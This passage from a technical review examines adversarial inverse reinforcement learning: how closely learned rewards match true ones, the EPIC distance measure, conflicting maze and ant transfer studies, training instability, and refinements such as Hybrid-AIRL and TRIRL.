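In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) analyse rewards that are weighted sums of d known features, fitted by an exact version of maximum-causal-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. They prove that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of expert traces, so 100 times as many traces make the error itself about ten times smaller. They also show that when the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward has the assumed form, no method can do better than a constant times λd/n,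 where λ is the temperature.

Earlier guarantees for recovering the weights required the expert to cover all the states reasonably evenly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour avoid this requirement with an error measure that weights each direction in which the reward could be wrong by its effect on the expert's choices. In the three-state example, the reward of state 3 has zero weight because no action changes how often the state occurs. In the version where one action changes that frequency by a percentage point, the weight is tiny. The measured error can therefore be small even if the reward is badly wrong in a state that the expert rarely influences. A small error means that the learned reward predicts the expert's behaviour well in the training environment, but that isn't enough if the environment is going to change.

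Random dynamics also cause difficulties in this theory, because they make finding the reward under which the traces are most probable a non-convex problem, so a search can get stuck at a poor solution. The method that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour analyse stays convex but may need more traces than necessary. It is an open question whether any algorithm can be both efficient with data and practical to compute, even for small environments with finitely many states.

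Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, allow the reward to depend on the state and action in more general ways. Many such rewards fit the expert's policy, so they select the one with the smallest average squared value. To estimate it, they estimate the policy, multiply its logarithm by the temperature, which they assume is known, and add the potential shaping that gives this minimum.

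This makes the target unique, but the target needn't be the true reward. For the experts who press button 1 in 71.1% of cases, the rule gives A a reward 0.45 higher than B, and button 1 a reward 0.50 higher than button 2. It divides the preference almost equally between the state and the button, which is wrong both for the expert who prefers A and for the one who finds button 2 harder. More traces would only make the estimate of this split more accurate.

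The general setting also needs far more data. Belomestny and colleagues prove that the squared error falls as N^(−2β/(2β+d)), up to logarithmic factors, and they prove a lower bound with the same exponent. Here N is the number of recorded steps, d is the number of values that describe a state, and β is the smoothness of the expert's Q-function (roughly, the number of times it can be differentiated). With β = 2 and d = 20, the exponent is −1/6, so halving the squared error takes 64 times as many steps.

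## How close have learned rewards come to the true one in experiments?

Researchers test a learned reward either by training a new policy on it and scoring that policy on the true reward, or by comparing the two reward functions directly. For AIRL, the results range from almost exact recovery to complete failure, and two well-known studies got opposite results in the same maze.

### Small random problems

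Fu and colleagues began their 2017 experiments with the 16-state problems, in which only actions in state 0 earn a reward. They drew the transition probabilities at random, started every episode in state 1 and stored g and h in tables instead of neural networks.

"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested AIRL with a state-only g(s) and with a g(s,a) that could also depend on the action. After all the rewards were shifted to the same average, the reward learned with g(s) matched the true reward, while the one learned with g(s,a) was a shaped advantage.

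They then drew new transition probabilities and computed a new policy for each reward. The policy for the state-only reward did as well as one for the true reward. The policy for the action-dependent reward did only slightly better than choosing at random, as theory predicts if that reward is exactly the advantage. In that case, the learner repeats the expert's old action probabilities, although the actions now lead to unrelated states.

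In the state-only experiment, the learned reward matched the true one more closely than the theory guarantees. Random transition matrices normally give each action several possible outcomes, and in the earlier three-state example with random outcomes, AIRL's learned reward was far from the true one. Averaging h over the possible next states would reduce this error, but Fu and colleagues don't describe doing so. They also show the match only as a heat map and don't report a numerical error.

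### A maze and an ant that change after training

In the next experiment, a point moves through a small two-dimensional maze towards a goal. It has to go around a wall on the left in the training maze and on the right in the test maze. Fu and colleagues learned a reward in the training maze, used it to train a new policy in the test maze, and scored that policy on the true reward.

They also tried changing the body instead of the maze. A simulated four-legged robot called the ant learns to run forwards, and for the test they disabled and shrank two of its front legs. The scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better:

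| Method | Changed maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state-action reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAIL, policy copied from training | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, AIRL's state-only reward was nearly as useful as the true one. Its action-dependent reward did about as badly as the policy copied from GAIL, and both led the point back to the old route, which the wall now blocks. The GAN-GCL scores are less informative, because that method did badly even on tasks that didn't change.

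The ant result is weaker. The ants that failed to move forward scored between −41 and −59. If we count from −45, the score with the state-only reward is about halfway to the score with the true reward. The disabled ant did find a new way to move, though. It turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, whereas the healthy ant ran sideways. We can't tell from the score whether the shortfall comes from errors in the reward or from a policy that hadn't learned to maximise it.

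### Imitation benchmarks

Fu and colleagues also ran AIRL on four standard tasks where nothing changes after training. Here they scored the generator policy, the one that AIRL trains alongside the reward:

| | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | −179.6 | 1537.9 | 141.1 | 1811.2 |
| AIRL, state-action | −204.7 | 1238.6 | 139.1 | 1839.8 |
| AIRL, state-only | −221.5 | 1089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
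| GAIL | −226.0 | 1358.7 | 140.2 | 1642.8 |
| GAN-GCL | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
| Random policy | −654.5 | −108.1 | −11.5 | −988.4 |

The action-dependent version of AIRL, which failed both transfer tests, imitates the expert better than the state-only version on all four tasks. The gap is largest on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, where the state-only version's score is 67% of the way from the random policy's score to the expert's. This is possibly because the usual HalfCheetah reward penalizes the effort of each action, which a state-only reward can't represent.

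Fu and colleagues concede that one could regard these experiments as "testing on the training set". The experiments also don't test the finished reward, because the generator policy learned from a training signal that kept changing. A good generator shows that the whole sequence of signals led to good behaviour, but the last signal might not do so by itself.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

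The usual test of a learned reward is to train a policy on it and watch what the policy does, but this can mislead. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that a correct reward gets a bad score if the policy fails to maximise it, while a wrong reward gets a good score if its errors don't affect behaviour in the test environment. Suppose the user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B third. The agent correctly goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, which the user likes least.

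"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" defines the EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) distance, which compares reward functions without training a policy. Potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number don't affect the distance, since neither changes the best policy.

The first step removes the shaping by replacing the reward R with

C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',U,X') − R(s,U,X') − γR(X,U,X')]

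Here X and X' are random states and U is a random action, all drawn independently from fixed distributions. If shaping raises the potential of s by 1, R(s,a,s') and the average of R(s,U,X') both fall by 1, and the changes cancel because the formula subtracts that average. Raising the potential of s' by 1 adds γ to R(s,a,s') and subtracts γ from the average of γR(s',U,X'), so these changes also cancel. The last term removes any constant.

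The second step measures how well the results agree. Draw many transitions from a chosen *coverage distribution*, compute C for both rewards on each transition, and find the Pearson correlation ρ between the two sets of numbers. The EPIC distance is

√((1 − ρ)/2)

This is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

In the two-state environment, for example, the true reward is 1 for a move from A and 0 for a move from B. With both states equally likely, the first step of the distance calculation converts this to 0.45 for a move to A and −0.45 for a move to B. The full f that AIRL learns is −0.341 for a move to A and −1.241 for a move to B. For f, the same step only subtracts the average, −0.791, which also gives 0.45 and −0.45. The distance between the true reward and f is therefore 0, even though their original values are different.

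The choice of coverage distribution can greatly change the distance. Suppose f depends on the button instead of the destination. The distance is still 0 on transitions from the original environment, where button 1 always leads to A, but it is 1 on transitions from the environment with swapped destinations.

For state-only rewards, C reduces to γ times the difference between the reward of s' and the average reward. The distance therefore depends only on how well the two rewards correlate over the states the transitions lead to. If AIRL's guarantee holds, it learns the true reward plus a constant, and the distance is 0.

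### What a small distance guarantees

A small EPIC distance limits the *regret*, which is the true return we lose by following the best policy for the learned reward instead of the best policy for the true one. Gleave and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions,

regret ≤ 16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ)

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖ is the root-mean-square size of the true reward over the coverage distribution. K measures how well that distribution covers what the policies do. If either of the two best policies makes some transition ten times as often as the coverage distribution does, K must be at least 10. If the distribution leaves out a transition that one of them makes, no K is large enough and the bound doesn't apply.

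The bound holds for any dynamics that the coverage distribution covers, even ones the learner has never experienced, whereas the usual test applies only to the environment where it is run. In one small grid example, two rewards with an EPIC distance of 0.27 have the same best policy when every move succeeds but different best policies when the agent can slip.

In practice, the bound is very loose. In a problem with 16 states and 4 actions, a uniform coverage distribution can require a K of up to 1,024. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 in one state, ‖R‖ is 0.25, and the bound becomes 40,960 × D. No policy can lose more than 10 in this problem, so the bound is informative only if D is below about 0.00024. The theorem shows that regret disappears as D approaches 0, but at the distances measured for AIRL, we need experiments to learn how D relates to performance.

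Low regret does not guarantee that the learned reward is close to the true one. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, every policy has the same return, so even a completely wrong reward causes no regret.

### The same maze, with a different result

Gleave and colleagues used Fu and colleagues' maze to test whether EPIC distance predicts performance. They trained an expert on the true reward and gave AIRL 100,000 recorded steps of its behaviour. Because AIRL's results varied so much between runs, they ran it five times and kept the run with the highest true return. They then trained new policies from scratch on the learned reward, with nine random seeds, in both the original maze and the one with the moved wall.

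For comparison, they learned two more rewards from information that AIRL doesn't get. One came from regression on the true reward values, and the other from a program that used the true reward to compare short pieces of behaviour. They also designed a deliberately misleading reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal.

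| Reward | EPIC, random coverage | EPIC, expert coverage | EPIC, mixed coverage | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state-action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
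| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

AIRL's generator policies did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.43 for the state-only version and −5.05 for the state-action version. But policies trained from scratch on the final learned rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7, respectively, in the same maze.

Converting the distances under random coverage back to correlations with the true reward gives about 0.35 for the state-only reward, about −0.20 for the state-action reward, and above 0.99 for the regression reward. The methods were not tested on equal terms, because regression and comparisons had access to the true reward all over the maze, while AIRL had only the traces of an expert heading for the goal.

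Gleave and colleagues suggest that AIRL's rewards are reasonable on the transitions the generator makes, but not on the different transitions a new policy makes while it is still learning. A new policy starts by moving at random, and the final classifier may have little recent data about random movements because the generator stopped making them long ago.

Even with coverage from an expert policy, though, the state-only reward has a distance of 0.520 from the true reward, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.46. "Reasonable" therefore can't mean close to the true reward. The learned reward may have been just good enough to keep an already competent policy on its route.

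The Mirage row shows that a low EPIC distance can also be misleading. The random policy and the expert rarely reach the spot with the false reward, so the distance is tiny under both, yet a policy trained on Mirage fails. The mixed coverage comes from a policy that switches between expert and random actions, so it gets around the wall and then wanders. Under this coverage, the distance rises to 0.397. Gleave and colleagues recommend coverage that includes all plausible transitions without wasting samples on impossible ones.

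"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" also tests two other distance measures. Episode Return Correlation correlates the total returns of whole episodes. It is quick to compute, but it can give any answer when episodes start in different states, because shaping then changes each return by a different amount. Nearest Point in Equivalence Class searches for the shaped and rescaled version of one reward that is closest to the other. This distance should never exceed 1, but the search is inexact, and it gave AIRL's state-only reward a distance of 2.7 under expert coverage. That was twice the comparison reward's distance from the true reward, while under random coverage it was 96 times the comparison reward's distance. EPIC ranked the rewards learned by the four methods in the same order under all three distributions.

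### Why do the two studies disagree?

Both studies found that the state-only reward was better than the state-action one, but their results differ on whether it was good enough to train a new policy. In the changed maze, a new policy trained on the state-only reward scored 0.4 points lower than one trained on the true reward in Fu and colleagues' study, and 16 points lower in Gleave and colleagues'.

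Unlinked states can't explain the failure in the original maze, although nobody has shown that this maze links all its states, as AIRL's guarantee requires. Removing the shaping term from f doesn't change the best policy, so if training had reached its ideal end, a new policy that maximised g in the original maze would behave like the expert. Either training stopped short of that end, or the new policies failed to maximise a usable reward.

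We can't tell which it was from a high EPIC distance alone. In the earlier grid with moves only to neighbouring cells, we could add 9 to every white cell and subtract 10 from every black one without changing the expert's behaviour. If the grid were 10 × 10 with a goal worth 1 on a black cell, the EPIC distance between this changed reward and the true one would be about 0.74 with uniform coverage. A new policy could still behave perfectly on that grid, but this could be hard to learn because the goal's reward is small compared with the bonuses and penalties.

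The studies also used different kinds of function for g. Fu and colleagues used a linear function, and Gleave and colleagues used a neural network with two hidden layers. If the inputs are the point's coordinates, a linear reward can only slope in one direction across the maze. The slope fitted along the expert's route therefore also sets the reward in places the expert never visited, whereas a neural network can take almost any value there. A linear g helps if the goal lies at the top of the slope, but success with it may not carry over to tasks with a more complicated reward.

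Fu and colleagues also trained the classifier on policy samples from the previous 20 rounds, because a classifier trained only on current samples can forget what it learned about earlier policies. They added this step to make it easier to train a new policy from scratch with the finished reward. Gleave and colleagues don't list this step among their settings. They chose the best of five runs, but that favours AIRL, so it can't explain AIRL's poor result.

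### Later transfers of the maze and ant rewards

Training time may also be part of the explanation. Gleave and colleagues ran AIRL for 1 million environment steps. Zhang and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on the criticisms of AIRL, treat the maze reward as learned only after 4 million steps and the ant reward after 9 million.

They repeated Fu and colleagues' two transfers and added three harder ones, two to a maze with a more complicated layout and one to an ant with legs twice as long. For each transfer, they learned the reward with PPO or SAC as AIRL's policy optimiser, then trained the new policy with PPO or SAC. They reported learning curves over five runs. When they learned the reward with PPO and trained the new policy with SAC, the curve came close to that of SAC on the true reward in all five transfers. Rewards learned with SAC transferred badly, whichever optimiser trained the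 new policy.

The transfer between the two simple mazes also went well with PPO at both stages. Gleave and colleagues used PPO at both stages too, so PPO alone can't explain their failure.

Zhang and colleagues also checked that success didn't depend on when they stopped training the reward. They saved the maze reward at six points between 4 and 5 million steps and the ant reward at six points between 9 and 10 million, and new policies did consistently well with all of them. Changing the amount of expert data to 10,000 or 1 million steps made little difference.

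These are the best transfer results for AIRL on the two tasks, but they are weak evidence that g equals the true reward. In the algorithm as Zhang and colleagues write it, the transferred reward is the training signal r̂ = f − log π, where π is the old policy, held fixed. At the ideal end of training, r̂ is 0 on every step, so a new policy could learn nothing from it. If their code follows the written algorithm, the transfers worked because training had not reached the point that the guarantee describes.

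Their explanation for SAC's poor results has changed. The first paper attributes them to SAC's entropy bonus, using a proof that assumes an expert who maximises reward alone, whereas AIRL's guarantee assumes an expert who also values entropy. The later random-matrix paper by Zhang and colleagues attributes them to the extra variance that comes from reusing data collected by older policies. The experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations, because SAC differs from PPO in both respects.

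### How fast does a reward lose its value away from the data?

If Gleave and colleagues are right that a learned reward is reliable only where training had data, performance should fall as a new policy moves further from that data. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this with methods other than AIRL in RecSim, which simulates users receiving recommendations. The users tire of what they see, so the traces concentrate on a few kinds of state. The researchers then made each user's favourite genre rarer among the available items, which pushed the best policy into states the traces rarely covered.

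For two existing methods, IQ-Learn and GenPQR, the return fell by 17.1 and 17.6 percentage points, respectively, for each additional tenth of its time that the new policy spent outside the original data. The study's own method, LowRank, showed no clear decline. Its return rose by an estimated 2.6 points (95% confidence interval −3.2 to 8.3).

The researchers had considered two other environments, a set of four connected rooms and a motorway. They found that ordinary traces there already covered the features that matter for the reward, so plausible changes to the dynamics didn't take the new policy clearly outside the data. A transfer test can therefore look demanding even when it tests the learned reward very little.

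### Direct comparisons with the true reward in 2026

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, compared nine methods by correlating each learned reward with the true one on the same states and actions. The tasks were three mazes, a robot arm in a kitchen, a robot hand turning a pen, and pushing a T-shaped block into place. Each figure for AIRL is an average over five runs:

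| Task | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Medium maze | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Large maze | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Kitchen | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Pushing the block | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Turning the pen | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Average | 0.66 | 0.74 |

Rank correlation depends only on how the rewards order the samples, so a learned reward that distorts the scale can still score well. AIRL's averages are close to those of the best older methods in the comparison, and the new method by Chen and colleagues has the highest averages, at 0.77 and 0.85. It recovers the reward in stages from a fixed dataset, without alternating between updates to the reward and the policy.

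These correlations aren't comparable with the lower 0.35 for AIRL's state-only reward in Gleave and colleagues' maze, because the tasks and samples differ and Chen and colleagues didn't remove potential shaping first. A reward that differs from the true one only by harmless shaping could therefore have a low correlation in their table. A high correlation doesn't guarantee good behaviour either, because a few large errors in places a new policy can reach may be enough to mislead it, as happens with Mirage.

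### When the new policy beats the generator

In Gleave and colleagues' maze, the generator did much better than policies trained from scratch on its reward. Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026), in *Does Latent Context Help?*, found a large gap in the opposite direction. They used 3,186 recorded voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic, on a map of 14,206 hexagonal cells. Real captains have no written reward function to compare the learned one with, so the researchers measured how often a new agent, trained with PPO on the frozen reward, reached the destination on voyages it hadn't trained on.

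The map comes closer to meeting AIRL's conditions than most benchmarks do, because each move has one outcome and neighbouring hexagons usually share a third neighbour, which links their states.

New agents trained on the state-only g from the full version of AIRL reached the destination 80.9% of the time. Those trained with a simpler version, which uses an unsplit f(s,a) as the reward, reached it 59.1% of the time, compared with 8.9% for random moves. A variant of the simpler version also infers hidden preferences for each ship. New agents trained on its reward succeeded 59.2% of the time, but its own generator reached the destination on only 4.2% of voyages, so the generator's performance can be a poor guide to the quality of the reward.

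Reaching the destination is a lenient test of a learned reward. Agents trained on the frozen signal from GAIL's classifier reached it 61.7% of the time, slightly more often than agents trained with the simpler version of AIRL, even though GAIL's signal should become constant if training ends ideally.

Vaidheeswaran and colleagues also computed complete routes from the rewards and compared them with the real voyages. The routes from the simpler AIRL and its ship-specific variant were 12 to 14 times too long. A plain linear reward, fitted by maximum causal entropy, gave the most realistic routes. At its farthest point, a typical route was 45.6 km from the real one. But new agents trained on the linear reward did worst at reaching the destination. Their success rate peaked at 38.5% and then fell to 17.5% as they learned to loiter in high-reward areas.

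## Why is the training unstable, and which changes help?

AIRL's guarantee applies when training converges, but many runs never converge. The policy and the classifier learn from each other, so an error in one distorts the next update of the other.

### When the classifier separates the data too easily

The training signal r̂ can guide the policy only if the classifier rates the policy's better steps higher. With continuous states, hardly any two steps are identical, so a large network can memorise the recorded expert steps. It then outputs a D near 1 on those steps and near 0 on all the policy's steps, including those as good as the expert's. As with full-trace classifiers, the gradient of f then almost vanishes, so f stops improving. Every policy step receives a large negative r̂, and the differences between steps depend mostly on how the network happens to interpolate between data points.

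This can also happen without memorising. A robot that falls over immediately shares almost no states with one that runs. Many different boundaries separate the two sets of states perfectly, so the data don't determine in which direction r̂ should rise.

*Integrating AIRL-Based Reward Estimation into a Control Method Using Fuzzy Inference* (Ishihara, 2026) tracked r̂ during training on a simulated driving task, where a car must settle at a set distance behind another. If the policy matched the expert, r̂ would average zero. In all 20 runs of AIRL, the average stayed below zero, and after one early recovery it fell almost steadily. The trained policies solved 72.1% of the 580 training problems on average, ranging from 49.1% in the worst run to 92.9% in the best.

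Zhang and colleagues counter overfitting by updating the policy several times after each classifier update, so the policy can catch up. This is safe as long as AIRL recomputes −log π for each update.

### Forgetting, and the cost of remembering

In each round, the classifier learns to distinguish the current policy from the expert. Suppose a maze has two dead ends, and an early policy walks into the left one. Training lowers f there, and the policy switches to the right one. Training then lowers f on the right, but the new data contains no steps on the left. Because one network computes f for every state, updates for other states can raise f on the left again, and the policy may return there. Even if it doesn't, a new policy trained on the finished reward could walk into the left dead end.

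Fu and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping samples from the previous 20 rounds, so the left dead end stays in the data for 20 rounds after the policy last entered it. In a long run, the classifier can still forget early mistakes because older samples are dropped.

Old samples can also make the policy overshoot. In the earlier state with two actions, the expert picks action 1 with probability 0.711. If the policy has just reached 0.711 too but averaged 0.6 over the stored rounds, the classifier is trained on data in which action 1 is more common for the expert than for the policy. If the formula for D contains the current policy's probabilities, r̂ is then 0.170 for action 1 and −0.325 for action 2, although it should be zero for both, so the policy moves past 0.711.

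We can calculate how much this matters. Let z be the policy's log-odds of choosing action 1, which are 0.9 for the expert. With an up-to-date classifier, r̂ is higher for action 1 than for action 2 by 0.9 − z. A common kind of policy update multiplies each action's probability by exp(k r̂), where k is the step size, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. This gives

z_new = z + k(0.9 − z).

Each round multiplies the policy's signed distance from the expert by 1 − k. The distance halves when k = 0.5, and also when k = 1.5, although the policy then overshoots the expert. Above k = 2, each overshoot is larger than the previous error, so the policy swings more and more widely.

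If the classifier is one round behind, the limit on k falls from 2 to 1. If it learns from an equal mixture of the last 20 rounds, the limit near the expert's policy is 20 × (1 − cos 9°), or about 0.25. Training on this mixture would therefore require policy steps about one-eighth as large as an up-to-date classifier allows.

We can avoid the delay by using the mixture's average action probability in the formula for D while fitting f, and then subtracting the current policy's log π when computing r̂. In this example, the best f is again log π_E, however old the samples are.

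### SAC or PPO?

Zhang and colleagues recommend SAC for imitation, but PPO for learning a reward that will be reused. In their imitation experiments on four simulated robots, with five runs each, AIRL learned faster and reached higher returns with SAC, which also benefited from several policy updates per classifier update. In their transfer experiments, rewards learned with PPO worked better than those learned with SAC.

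Their first explanation for the bad transfer, SAC's entropy bonus, rests on a theorem. If AIRL with SAC learns a state-only reward r' that reproduces the expert's policy π*, then

r'(s) = r(s) + γE[φ(s')] − φ(s) + γαE[log π*(a'|s')],

where φ is some function of the state and α is the weight of SAC's entropy bonus. The last term depends on the expert's policy, and therefore on the training environment.

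This term appears in the proof because the expert's Q follows the ordinary equation and the learner's follows the soft one. If both follow the soft equation, as AIRL assumes, the term cancels. If the expert is soft-optimal and the learner has no entropy bonus, the term returns with the opposite sign, and the same argument counts against PPO. The theorem's assumptions are also rarely all true at once, because an expert that maximises reward alone never takes an inferior action, while SAC's ideal policy takes every action with some probability.

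A better reason to suspect SAC is that it adds an entropy bonus with weight α to a training signal, r̂ = f − log π, that already contains one with weight 1. If the policy matches the expert and D is one half everywhere, r̂ is zero at every step. SAC then maximises only its own bonus, which pulls the policy towards choosing actions at random.

The earlier two-state environment shows what this does to the reward. State A is worth 1 more than state B, and the expert moves to A 71.1% of the time. Let w be the total weight of the entropy bonus and d the learned difference g(A) − g(B). When the policy and the classifier balance, two conditions hold:

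- The policy is soft-optimal for g at temperature w, so its log-odds of moving to A are z = 0.9d/w.
- The best f contains the log of the visit ratio between expert and policy. This ratio is higher for A than for B by 0.9 − z in log terms, and g absorbs the difference, so d = 1 + 0.9 − z.

Together they give d = 1.9w/(w + 0.9).

| Total entropy weight w | Policy moves to A | Learned difference d |
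|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.0% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 84.7% | 0.19 |
| 1 | 71.1% | 1 |
| 2 | 64.3% | 1.31 |

Using SAC with α = 1 on r̂ gives a w of 2, so the learned difference is 31% too large. More accurate classifiers or longer training wouldn't correct this error. With more states, the visit ratios could also change which states get higher rewards.

Too small an entropy bonus is worse in this example. Training PPO on f alone without a bonus, as in the imitation library's CartPole example, gives a total entropy weight w of 0, and the learned reward is the same for both states. PPO on r̂ without a further bonus and SAC with α = 1 on f alone both have the correct weight of 1. The total weight of the entropy bonus therefore matters more here than the choice of algorithm.

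In their later paper, Zhang and colleagues blame the instability on extra variance, which comes from weighting each action by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Algorithms that use these ratios do have this variance. PPO uses them when it makes several updates on one batch, but standard SAC doesn't.

SAC's reuse of data could still cause trouble in AIRL because the reward changes every round, and SAC's estimates of long-run value may reflect rewards that no longer apply. This problem disappears once the reward is frozen, which supports using SAC in the new environment.

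One could separate the two explanations by removing SAC's extra bonus but keeping its reuse of data. Zhang and colleagues came close by trying TD3, an algorithm that reuses data but has no entropy bonus. Its returns in the training maze varied widely across ten runs, so the experiment did not get as far as testing the quality of the reward. They attribute the vanishing gradients to TD3's deterministic policy, saying it explores too little to produce steps that overlap with the expert's. Running SAC on f alone, with α fixed at 1, would be a cleaner test.

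### More direct guidance from the expert's data

*Hybrid-AIRL* makes three changes to the version of AIRL with an unsplit f(s,a). The first adds behavioural cloning to the policy's loss, so the policy learns from the expert's recorded actions as well as from the classifier. The second adds random noise to the policy's actions before the classifier receives them. Cloning quickly makes the policy good, so the classifier would otherwise have few bad actions to learn from. The third, which applies only when the true rewards for the expert's steps are available, adds the squared difference between f and those rewards to the classifier's loss.

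The researchers tested the method on two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. The expert data came from online games and contained over a million decisions. They froze each learned reward, trained a new agent on it, and played that agent against one trained on the money won or lost in each hand. In a million simulated tournaments, the agent with the Hybrid-AIRL reward won 96 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the game's two forced bets) per hand, with a standard error of 14. The agent with the plain AIRL reward lost 693, with a standard error of 34. A player who folded every hand would lose 750, because each player's forced bet alternates between half a big blind and a whole one.

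The poker runs didn't use the true reward, so the improvement came from cloning and noise. Professional players consider a margin of 50 sizeable, so the result is strong evidence that Hybrid-AIRL's reward is more useful for training. The result doesn't show whether that reward is close to what the recorded players wanted. The data also left out folds, because the records don't include folded players' cards.

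The role of the true reward is less clear in the six other tasks, where new agents trained on Hybrid-AIRL's reward did at least as well as those trained on AIRL's. The researchers don't state the true reward's weight in these main runs. In a separate test on MountainCar, in which a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, a weight of about 0.25 improved the results. Some of the improvement in these tasks may therefore come from the true reward, which AIRL never gets.

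They also mapped which action each learned reward favours at every position and speed in MountainCar. AIRL's reward strongly favours pushing right and does not favour coasting anywhere, and the new agent never learns to rock the car back and forth. Hybrid-AIRL's reward favours pushing left, pushing right and coasting in different regions, and the new agent reaches the goal.

But MountainCar's true reward is −1 for every step, whatever the agent does, so a map of it would show no favoured action anywhere. Hybrid-AIRL's map instead shows something like the expert's policy, as we would expect from an unsplit f. The added loss pulls f towards −1 on every expert step, while the classifier's loss pulls it towards the log-probabilities of the expert's actions. Giving the true reward all the weight made the results worse, perhaps because a network that only has to output −1 on expert steps can output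 −1 everywhere.

Ishihara stabilises training on the driving task by letting the policy and the classifier share parameters, so that one update trains both. The policy uses small networks that rate how well the situation fits descriptions such as "long distance" or "fast". The classifier's f is built from the same networks and is highest when the ratings for the car's next state match those in the demonstration at the same moment. The success rate on the training problems rose from 72.1% to 98.1%, and the average number of training passes through the problems fell from 747 to 49.

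This f rewards keeping up with a particular recording, which makes training easier, but we can learn little from it about the driver's aims. It also has no separate reward term, so AIRL's guarantee doesn't apply. The evidence comes from one simple task, and Ishihara had already chosen by hand the driving rule for each kind of situation in it.

### Smaller steps for the reward

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning was stable before AIRL because it found the soft-optimal policy for each new reward before changing the reward again. This takes too much computation for a robot. Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to keep the reward and policy matched without solving the whole problem each time. Their method, TRIRL, starts with a reward r of zero and a uniformly random policy π, and then repeats four operations:

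1. Run π and train a classifier on its steps and the expert's. The classifier's log-odds L estimate the log of the ratio between the expert's visits to a step and the policy's.
2. Propose the reward r̃ = r + ε(cL − r), where ε is the step size and c sets how closely the policy should match the expert.
3. Improve the policy on r̃, with a penalty of η times its KL divergence from the old policy.
4. Replace the proposal with r + (ε/(1 + η))(cL − r), which is a smaller step in the same direction.

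The last operation works because log π equals the advantage. The penalised policy is soft-optimal for (r̃ + η log π)/(1 + η). Since the old policy π was soft-optimal for r, log π equals r plus potential shaping, which doesn't affect behaviour. So the new policy is also soft-optimal for (r̃ + ηr)/(1 + η), which is the corrected reward.

In the example with two actions, let c = 9, ε = 0.5 and η = 9. The first classifier gives a difference in L of 0.9, so the proposed reward is 4.05 higher for action 1. A soft-optimal policy for this reward would choose action 1 98% of the time, compared with 71.1% for the expert. The penalty limits the policy to 60%, which is exactly soft-optimal for the corrected reward, where the difference is 0.405. The policy reaches 65% in the next round and settles at 69%. A larger c would bring it closer to the expert.

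AIRL uses each classifier's output directly as the policy's training signal. TRIRL adds that output to a reward that accumulates over all rounds, so what the classifier learned about earlier policies fades gradually. In theory, every round brings the policy closer to the expert. This guarantee requires exact visit ratios and exact policy updates, which Diwan and colleagues acknowledge neural networks can only approximate.

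They compared TRIRL with AIRL over 20 runs per task. "Retraining" means training a new policy from scratch on the frozen reward, and "transfer" means doing so after a change to the maze, the robot's body or the physics. The expert scores about 1:

| Task | Training: TRIRL | Training: AIRL | Retraining: TRIRL | Retraining: AIRL | Transfer: TRIRL | Transfer: AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1.03 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
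| Ant | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| HalfCheetah, headwind | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| HalfCheetah, Mars gravity | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Hopper | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.12 | – | – |

Retraining a policy works much better with TRIRL's rewards than with AIRL's, even on Hopper, where AIRL's original policy imitated the expert better than TRIRL's did. The size of the advantage is less certain. In the maze, AIRL's policy scored only 0.45 before any transfer, although earlier studies got nearly expert performance from it there. Only some of AIRL's runs learned anything useful, and the averages include the failed runs. TRIRL's reward in these tests was also a linear function of learned features, which may have helped it outside the training data.

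Trust regions alone don't explain the improvement. Adding the same limit on policy updates to GAIL gave poor results, and so did removing the reward correction from TRIRL. TRIRL is more stable, but it has to store several past classifiers, and users have to choose a suitable limit on policy changes. It also doesn't remove the ambiguity from potential shaping. In a small grid, it recovered the expert's policy exactly but the reward only up to this ambiguity.

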